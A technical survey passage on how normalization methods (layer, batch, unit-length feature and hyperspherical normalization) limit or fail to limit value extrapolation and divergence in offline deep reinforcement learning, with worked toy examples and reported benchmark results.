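A direct test would have to change co-adaptation without changing the values. It would be better to change the ratio Σφ·φ′ / Σ‖φ‖², which determines whether TD learning on fixed features must fail, than to rescale the features. Doubling the features and halving the last-layer weights isn't enough, because it leaves this ratio unchanged and, under plain SGD, has the same effect as quadrupling the last layer's learning rate and quartering that of the layer below.

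The experimenter would make two copies of a value network that has learned good values offline, using a simulator that can supply true values. An added loss would raise the ratio in one copy and lower it in the other, while a second term held the values fixed at recorded pairs, next pairs and a sample of unvisited states. Both copies would then return to ordinary TD learning on the same batches, while the experimenter recorded the policy's return, the spurious values at the unvisited states, and SEEM. A third copy, with a plain penalty on feature length in place of DR3, would show whether DR3 helps because it targets dot products or only because it shrinks features.

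If the first two copies decay at the same rate, co-adaptation is a by-product. If the copy with the higher ratio decays sooner while SEEM is negative in both, co-adaptation is harmful in itself, as the 2021 theory claims. If that copy decays sooner only once its SEEM turns positive, co-adaptation causes harm through the feedback loop, and the 2021 and 2023 theories describe two stages of one process. No published study appears to include this comparison.

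## Does normalization correct the extrapolation or only cap it?

On present evidence, layer normalization mostly caps the extrapolation rather than correcting it. Many researchers add it to the value network, where it limits feature length, though they still disagree about whether long, aligned features cause bad values. It recentres and rescales a layer's outputs for each input, which stops a ReLU network's predictions from growing without limit far from the data and often prevents value divergence. But it gives the network no information about the value of an unvisited state, and the highest estimates can still lie outside the data.

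### Why the prediction levels off

For a layer of k units with outputs h, layer normalization computes

LN(h) = (h − mean(h)) / std(h)

Layer normalization computes the mean and standard deviation over the k units, separately for each input. Most implementations then apply a learned scale and shift to each unit, which the formula here omits. Doubling h doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so LN(2h) = LN(h).

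Suppose that the first hidden layer computes Wx + b before its ReLU, and that the input moves outward along a ray to tx. Then

LN(tWx + b) = LN(Wx + b/t) → LN(Wx) as t → ∞

Far along a ray tx, normalizing the first layer's output tWx + b cancels the distance t and shrinks the effect of the bias b toward zero, provided the entries of Wx are not all equal. The input to every later layer then barely changes, so the prediction approaches a constant that depends on the ray's direction. Normalization in a later layer has the same effect, because far from the origin the outputs of the earlier ReLU layers also grow in proportion to t.

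A hypothetical network with one input, x, illustrates this. Its three hidden units output x, 1 and −x before normalization. The prediction is 4 times the first unit's ReLU output plus 2 times the third's.

| x | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.92 |
| 10 | 40 | 4.73 |
| 100 | 400 | 4.88 |
| −100 | 200 | 2.44 |

The normalized prediction approaches 4.90 on the right and 2.45 on the left. If the data ended at x = 1, the network would still score every input with x > 1 higher than the input at x = 1, by up to 73%.

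### A bound that depends on the last layer

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, turned this into a limit on the value itself. If ψ is the normalized output of the last hidden layer, before its ReLU, then

|Q| = |w·relu(ψ)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖relu(ψ)‖ ≤ ‖w‖ ‖ψ‖ ≤ ‖w‖

The limit holds for every state and action, whether or not the data contain it. The last step assumes that ψ has a length of at most 1. With the formula above, its length is √k, so the limit is really √k ‖w‖, or 16‖w‖ for a layer of 256 units. (This correction, which leaves out the learned scale and shift, is not in the paper.)

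Ball and colleagues conclude that the values of unseen actions are unlikely to be much greater than those already seen in the data. That follows only if the recorded values are already close to the limit. If the recorded features have the greatest possible length but stand at 80° to w, their values reach only 17% of the limit, and another input could score almost six times as high under the same weights. (This too is an inference.)

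A loose cap on value estimates can still be enough for an agent that keeps acting, because new data can correct the overestimates that remain. Offline training has no new data to do this. Ball and colleagues trained agents online while drawing half of every training batch from an older dataset. They wanted the agents to be free to try unfamiliar, potentially good actions without letting the estimated values of those actions grow without limit. In one test, the older data consisted of 22 human demonstrations of a robot hand spinning a pen, opening a door or moving a ball. Agents with layer normalization outperformed earlier methods, while agents without it made no progress on any of the three tasks.

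### The one-layer theorem and its assumptions

Ziomek and colleagues proved that the predictions of infinitely wide plain ReLU networks can grow without bound outside the training data. In 2025 they also proved that a single layer normalization anywhere in such a network prevents this. For any finite training set, the expected prediction then stays below a finite bound at every input, however far it is from the data.

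Their proof uses the NTK. In a plain network, the kernel value of an input with itself, k(x, x), grows with the length of x. With layer normalization, it becomes a ratio of two quantities that grow at the same rate, so it stays below some constant C. The kernel value between two inputs can't exceed the larger of their values with themselves, so k(x, xᵢ) also stays below C for every training input xᵢ. The trained prediction is a weighted sum of these values, and the weights depend only on the training data, so it is bounded too. The bound loosens with more training points, with larger labels, and as the smallest eigenvalue of the training kernel matrix approaches zero. Ziomek and colleagues note that the bound covers the worst possible dataset and may be far from tight on an ordinary one.

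The theorem assumes an infinitely wide, fully connected network trained to convergence by gradient descent with squared loss. It also assumes that this smallest eigenvalue is positive, and it bounds the average over random initializations, not each trained network. An extension covers almost all popular activation functions. In the toy regressions with networks of ordinary size, it made little difference whether the normalization came before the first hidden layer, the last one or every one.

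Training is essential to the result. Ziomek and colleagues also show that, among all the parameter settings that fit a dataset perfectly, networks with layer normalization can produce arbitrarily large predictions. This doesn't contradict the bound of Ball and colleagues. Each of those networks has a limit of its own, but nothing in the architecture limits w, so they have no limit in common. (The comparison is an inference.)

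For value networks, the most important assumption is that the labels are fixed. In TD learning, each round of fitting produces the next round's targets. Suppose that the theorem allows predictions at the next inputs to reach three times the largest label. With zero rewards and γ = 0.99, the labels could then almost triple in every round without violating it. The theorem limits how far one round of fitting can extrapolate, but it does not limit a sequence of rounds. (This is an inference, with an invented factor.)

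### Unit-length features, and a batch that still diverges

Hussing and colleagues stopped divergence with a stricter constraint called output feature normalization, which scales the feature vector to unit length. They considered ordinary layer normalization but objected that its learned scale factors would have to be switched off, and that even then it would not guarantee small features everywhere.

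With unit-length features, a single transition can't excite itself through the last layer. The last layer's kernel ratio between the next pair and the trained pair is

c = φ(x*)·φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖² = cos(φ(x*), φ(x)) ≤ 1

and growth requires c to exceed 1/γ, which is about 1.01 at γ = 0.99.

Layer normalization before the ReLU gives no such guarantee. With four units, the vectors (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73) and (1, 1, −1, −1) are both correctly normalized. After the ReLU they become (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). If the first belongs to the trained pair and the second to the next pair, the ratio is 1.15, which is above the threshold. (This example and the calculations in the rest of this passage on a batch are not from the papers.)

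Several transitions together can diverge even when every feature vector has length 1. Take two recorded pairs with features (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both lead to next pairs with features (1, 1)/√2, halfway between them. Every dot product between a next pair and a recorded pair is 0.707, so with γ = 0.99 the matrix that carries TD errors from one update to the next is

A = [ −0.30  0.70 ; 0.70  −0.30 ]

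Its eigenvalues are −1.00 and 0.40. The second is SEEM, and because it is positive, errors that the two transitions share will grow.

Suppose all rewards are zero and w starts at (1, 1), so both recorded pairs have a value of 1. The next pairs have a value of 1.41, which makes both targets 1.40. Fitting these targets exactly changes w to (1.40, 1.40), and repeating the process raises the targets to 1.96, then 2.74. The targets grow because the next pairs' values rise by 71% of the increase in each recorded pair's value, a total of 141%.

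If the feature vectors of M recorded pairs are at right angles to one another and share a next feature vector in the middle, SEEM is γ√M − 1, or 8.9 for M = 100. Kumar and colleagues' divergence condition, derived from average feature dot products, would not detect the two-pair case because the dot products add up to 1.41, below the threshold of 2.02.

The example depends on the network never being trained on the shared next pair. If the data also included a transition that starts at that pair and ends the episode, the estimates would converge. In the example, normalization fixes the length of the features, so the growth goes into w instead. Hussing and colleagues found that their normalization did move the scale of the values into the last layer. After training on a fixed batch of experience, the normalized network had smaller weights overall, with much of their size in that layer.

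Their runs did not diverge, so the example shows only that divergence remains possible. On 15 simulated control tasks, agents with unit-length features that made 8 updates per environment step did about as well as ordinary agents that made 32 and periodically reset their networks. Weight decay and dropout reduced divergence in the earlier test, but not enough.

A guarantee of stability also requires some control over the last layer. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) proves that TD learning with layer normalization is stable in sufficiently wide networks if the update includes an extra regularization term. In the proof, widening the network removes most of the destabilizing effect of off-policy data, and the regularization cancels the rest, which involves only the last-layer weights. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* summarizes the conditions as bounded last-layer weights,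 a wide enough last hidden layer and inputs of bounded length. In the two-pair example, a penalty that shrinks w at a rate above 0.40 would stop the growth, but it would also pull correct values towards zero.

### What it does for offline training

Yue and colleagues proposed layer normalization to stop self-excitation because it changes the neural tangent kernel (NTK). When they mapped the NTK again with a normalization layer before each activation, it peaked at the reference point and decreased with distance, whereas without normalization it had grown.

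Smaller kernel values between recorded and next pairs should lower SEEM. Yue and colleagues support this by bounding SEEM above by the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. This bound is never negative, so it can't show that SEEM is negative, and in the two-pair example it allows a SEEM of up to 1.08. Their statement that layer normalization makes value iteration "non-expansive" is therefore stronger than this argument supports.

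They also measured SEEM directly on one Walker2d dataset, using TD3 without its averaged target network. Layer normalization kept SEEM low and the values stable. Weight normalization, which separates the length of each weight vector from its direction, also clearly reduced SEEM and made the divergence milder. Dropout and weight decay had little effect. An imitation term that kept the policy close to recorded actions lowered SEEM too, but it biased the policy.

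The most convincing results come from the locomotion datasets reduced to 1% of their transitions. The scores below are totals over the nine tasks, averaged over ten runs. TD3+BC is TD3 with an imitation term.

| Method, 1% of the data | Without layer normalization | With layer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 50 | 300 |
| TD3+BC | 70 | 228 |

With layer normalization, CQL rose from about 6 points per task to 33, still far below what the best methods reach on the full data. On the full datasets, layer normalization changed the scores very little. This pattern is consistent with layer normalization being a remedy for divergence, since it helped a great deal only where values were diverging.

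Results on AntMaze were similar. Layer normalization raised diffusion Q-learning's average score over the six mazes from 29.6 to 80.8, and its score in the large maze where it had failed from 1.6 to 65.4. Part of the gain may come from the policy, because stable values allowed Yue and colleagues to weaken the imitation term, which had kept the agent close to poor demonstrations.

### The highest values are still at the border

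In *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Kim and colleagues added layer normalization to the value network and repeated their search for the highest-valued actions. These actions averaged 0.94 of the maximum possible length on Hopper and 0.98 to 0.99 on the robot hand and the two AntMaze datasets. These averages are almost identical to those without normalization and still well above those of the recorded actions.

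This is what one should expect from a cap. Motor commands end at 1 or −1, probably well before the curve flattens. In the three-unit example, the normalized prediction still rises by 39% between x = 1 and x = 2. Inside the box of allowed actions, the agent needs only a slope to be drawn to a corner, and layer normalization bounds the height of a slope without reversing it. (The explanation is an inference.)

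Kim and colleagues therefore add two measures that push values down outside the data. The first is to multiply all rewards by a constant while keeping layer normalization. They explain this by comparing the network to a staircase. Five equal steps can approximate y = x between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.2, but for y = 5x the error can reach 1 unless the steps are made finer. Similarly, larger targets force the network to learn features that separate nearby inputs more sharply. Layer normalization is necessary because without it, the network could stretch the volume that the inputs occupy instead of learning finer features.

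Sharper features weaken the link between recorded actions and actions outside the data, so an update that raises the value of a recorded action raises the values of outside actions by less. In a cone-shaped regression task, raising the multiplier from 1 to 100 lowered the kernel between a point at the edge of the data and the region outside, and predictions far outside the data stayed closer to zero. In AntMaze, TD3+BC with layer normalization used more of its ReLU units as the multiplier rose, and its returns improved.

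The effect has to come from features that change during training. If the NTK stayed fixed, as it does in the theorem of Ziomek and colleagues, the expected prediction would be proportional to the labels. Multiplying the labels by 100 would then multiply every prediction by 100, inside and outside the data alike, and the ranking of actions would not change. (This is an inference from their formula.)

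The second measure trains the network on actions that no agent could take. Kim and colleagues sample action inputs at 100 to 1,000 times the allowed limit and train their values towards the lowest possible return,

Q_min = c · r_min / (1 − γ)

where c is the reward multiplier and r_min is the smallest reward. With c = 10, r_min = −1 and γ = 0.99, this is −1,000. They leave a wide gap between the allowed actions and the penalized ones so that the penalty barely disturbs the values of actions the agent can really choose. Since no target ever uses an impossible action, the false values assigned to it do not enter the bootstrapped targets directly.

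It may seem odd that a penalty 1,000 times beyond the limit could affect a choice inside it. In a plain network, a straight decline of 1,000 over a distance of 1,000 would lower the value by only 1 per unit. Layer normalization compresses distance. In the three-unit example, just over half of the total change between x = 1 and infinity has already happened by x = 2. Fixing the value far away can therefore tilt the prediction close to the data. (This explanation is also an inference.)

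Kim and colleagues report that the resulting method matches or beats earlier ones across their benchmarks, and that it was the only one to train successfully on the largest AntMaze both offline and with later online practice. The method can also use ensembles of 4 to 10 value networks, so the two measures may not fully explain these results. The measures deliberately bias estimates outside the data downwards rather than making them more accurate in general. This protects the agent if the trend was misleading, but hurts its performance if a good action lay outside the data.

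### Stability at the cost of return

Bu and colleagues provide the clearest case in which a stable value network did not produce a better agent. They trained 32 pairs of SAC agents on Walker2d, with four updates per environment step and the deliberately fragile network from their main study. The agents in each pair shared a random seed, but only one had layer normalization after each hidden layer of its value network. The automatic guard stopped 17 of the 32 runs without normalization and none of the runs with it.

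Normalization also slowed the early growth of the values in 31 of the 32 pairs. The median growth rate of their logarithm fell by about a quarter, from 0.160 to 0.121, so the values still rose in the normalized networks. These networks kept a higher effective rank and had almost no dormant units.

However, returns were worse with normalization. In the 15 pairs where the guard stopped neither agent, the median return over the last 10,000 steps was 84.8 with normalization and 251.7 without. This difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0015), so healthy-looking features and stable values are not enough for a good policy.

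The comparison leaves out every plain run that exploded, which might favour the plain networks. This probably explains little, because early value growth and best return were almost unrelated in the main Walker2d runs. A more serious limit is that the test covers only one task, one network size and 80,000 steps. Normalization may simply have slowed learning, and the normalized agents could have caught up later. The study doesn't compare estimates with true values, so it can't show whether normalization made the estimates more accurate.

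### Batch normalization has no fixed bound

Layer normalization normalizes a single input's activations across the units of a layer. Batch normalization works on one unit at a time, subtracting the unit's mean over the inputs in a batch and dividing by its standard deviation. It can also use stored averages of these statistics from earlier batches, which treats distant inputs very differently from using the current batch's statistics.

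With stored statistics, the mean and standard deviation are fixed numbers. Each unit's output is only shifted and rescaled, so a ReLU network remains linear along a distant ray and its prediction can grow without limit. With batch statistics, a single outlier among 256 inputs can lie at most about 16 standard deviations from the mean, because it also inflates the standard deviation. But its normalized output now depends on the other inputs in the batch, and it distorts theirs. (Both points are inferences from the formulas.)

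That dependence matters because recorded actions and the policy's actions come from different distributions. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Wang, Sudun and colleagues, 2025) tested the two modes on robot control from images. When the network scored the policy's actions with batch statistics, its value estimates became much more biased and more variable, and performance dropped sharply. Stored statistics worked better than no normalization.

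They first suspected noise from small batches, but larger batches barely helped. Adding one recorded pair to the batch for every two of the policy's pairs brought performance close to or above the level reached with stored statistics. The main cause was therefore the mismatch between recorded actions and the policy's actions. Yue and colleagues suggest a similar cause for their own result with batch normalization, in which SEEM started low but then rose, and the values oscillated.

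Batch normalization can be very effective in the right mode. *CrossQ* (2019) found that careful use of normalization makes the target network unnecessary. In *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026) studied 26 Atari games, where the network takes only the screen as input, so the mismatch between actions can't arise. They used C51, a relative of the deep Q-network that predicts a probability distribution over returns. Performance over training was 48% of plain C51's when the target computation used stored statistics and 154% when it used batch statistics, which also beat layer normalization.

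There the stored statistics had lagged behind the changing network, and performance improved steadily as Palenicek and colleagues made those statistics follow the current batch more closely. The less predictable normalizer produced the better agent in this case, even though it sets no fixed bound on the value of an unvisited state.

### Bounding the value itself

*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) introduces SimbaV2, an architecture that closes the gap used in the two-pair example. It keeps feature vectors at length 1 and also rescales the weight vectors to length 1 after every update. Some learned scaling factors remain free, so these constraints alone would not determine the size of the output.

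The output layer does that. Instead of one number, the network predicts probabilities for a fixed grid of possible returns between G_min and G_max, as C51 does. The value is the average of the grid under those probabilities:

Q(s, a) = Σ pᵢ Gᵢ, so G_min ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ G_max

The value stays inside this range whatever the weights or input. To fit the targets inside it, Lee and colleagues divide the rewards by a running measure of how much the returns vary, or by a larger number if needed to keep the highest return so far within G_max. *Momba* (2026), which extends the architecture to tasks with several rewards, scales each reward separately in a similar way, with a range symmetric around zero.

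| Method | What it bounds | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | size of a layer's outputs for each input, up to learned factors | last-layer weights, and the values with them |
| Unit-length features | length of φ | last-layer weights, and the values with them |
| Batch normalization, batch statistics | spread of each unit over a batch | last-layer weights, and the values with them |
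| Batch normalization, stored statistics | nothing for a single distant input | features and values, in proportion to distance |
| SimbaV2 | features, weight vectors and the value itself | errors, but only within the fixed range |

Averaged over 57 simulated control tasks, SimbaV2 scored 0.892, while its predecessor, which used layer normalization, scored 0.780. Removing single parts of SimbaV2's output design lowered the average by less than that gap, to 0.846 with an ordinary squared loss, 0.852 without reward scaling, and 0.868 without the step that keeps targets in range. These reduced versions were run three times per task, and their confidence intervals overlap with the full version's. But a version that kept the fixed range and reward scaling without the length constraints stopped improving at higher numbers of updates, so bounding the value was not a substitute for controlling the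 features.

The fixed range can also make learning fail. On easy tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, a good agent earns almost the same high return every time. The measured variation in returns then shrinks, and dividing the rewards by it inflates them. Without the extra limit, the targets left the range the network can represent and learning collapsed.

Bounding the range of values limits only the size of an error. If the range is −5 to 5, the network can still score an unvisited state at 5 when it is worth −5. A feedback loop that would have made values grow without bound could push them all to the upper limit, where the agent can no longer tell good actions from bad ones. This is an inference, and the range is invented for illustration. Lee and colleagues report their agents' returns and training stability, which are good evidence for the design as a whole but don't measure the accuracy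 of values at unvisited states.
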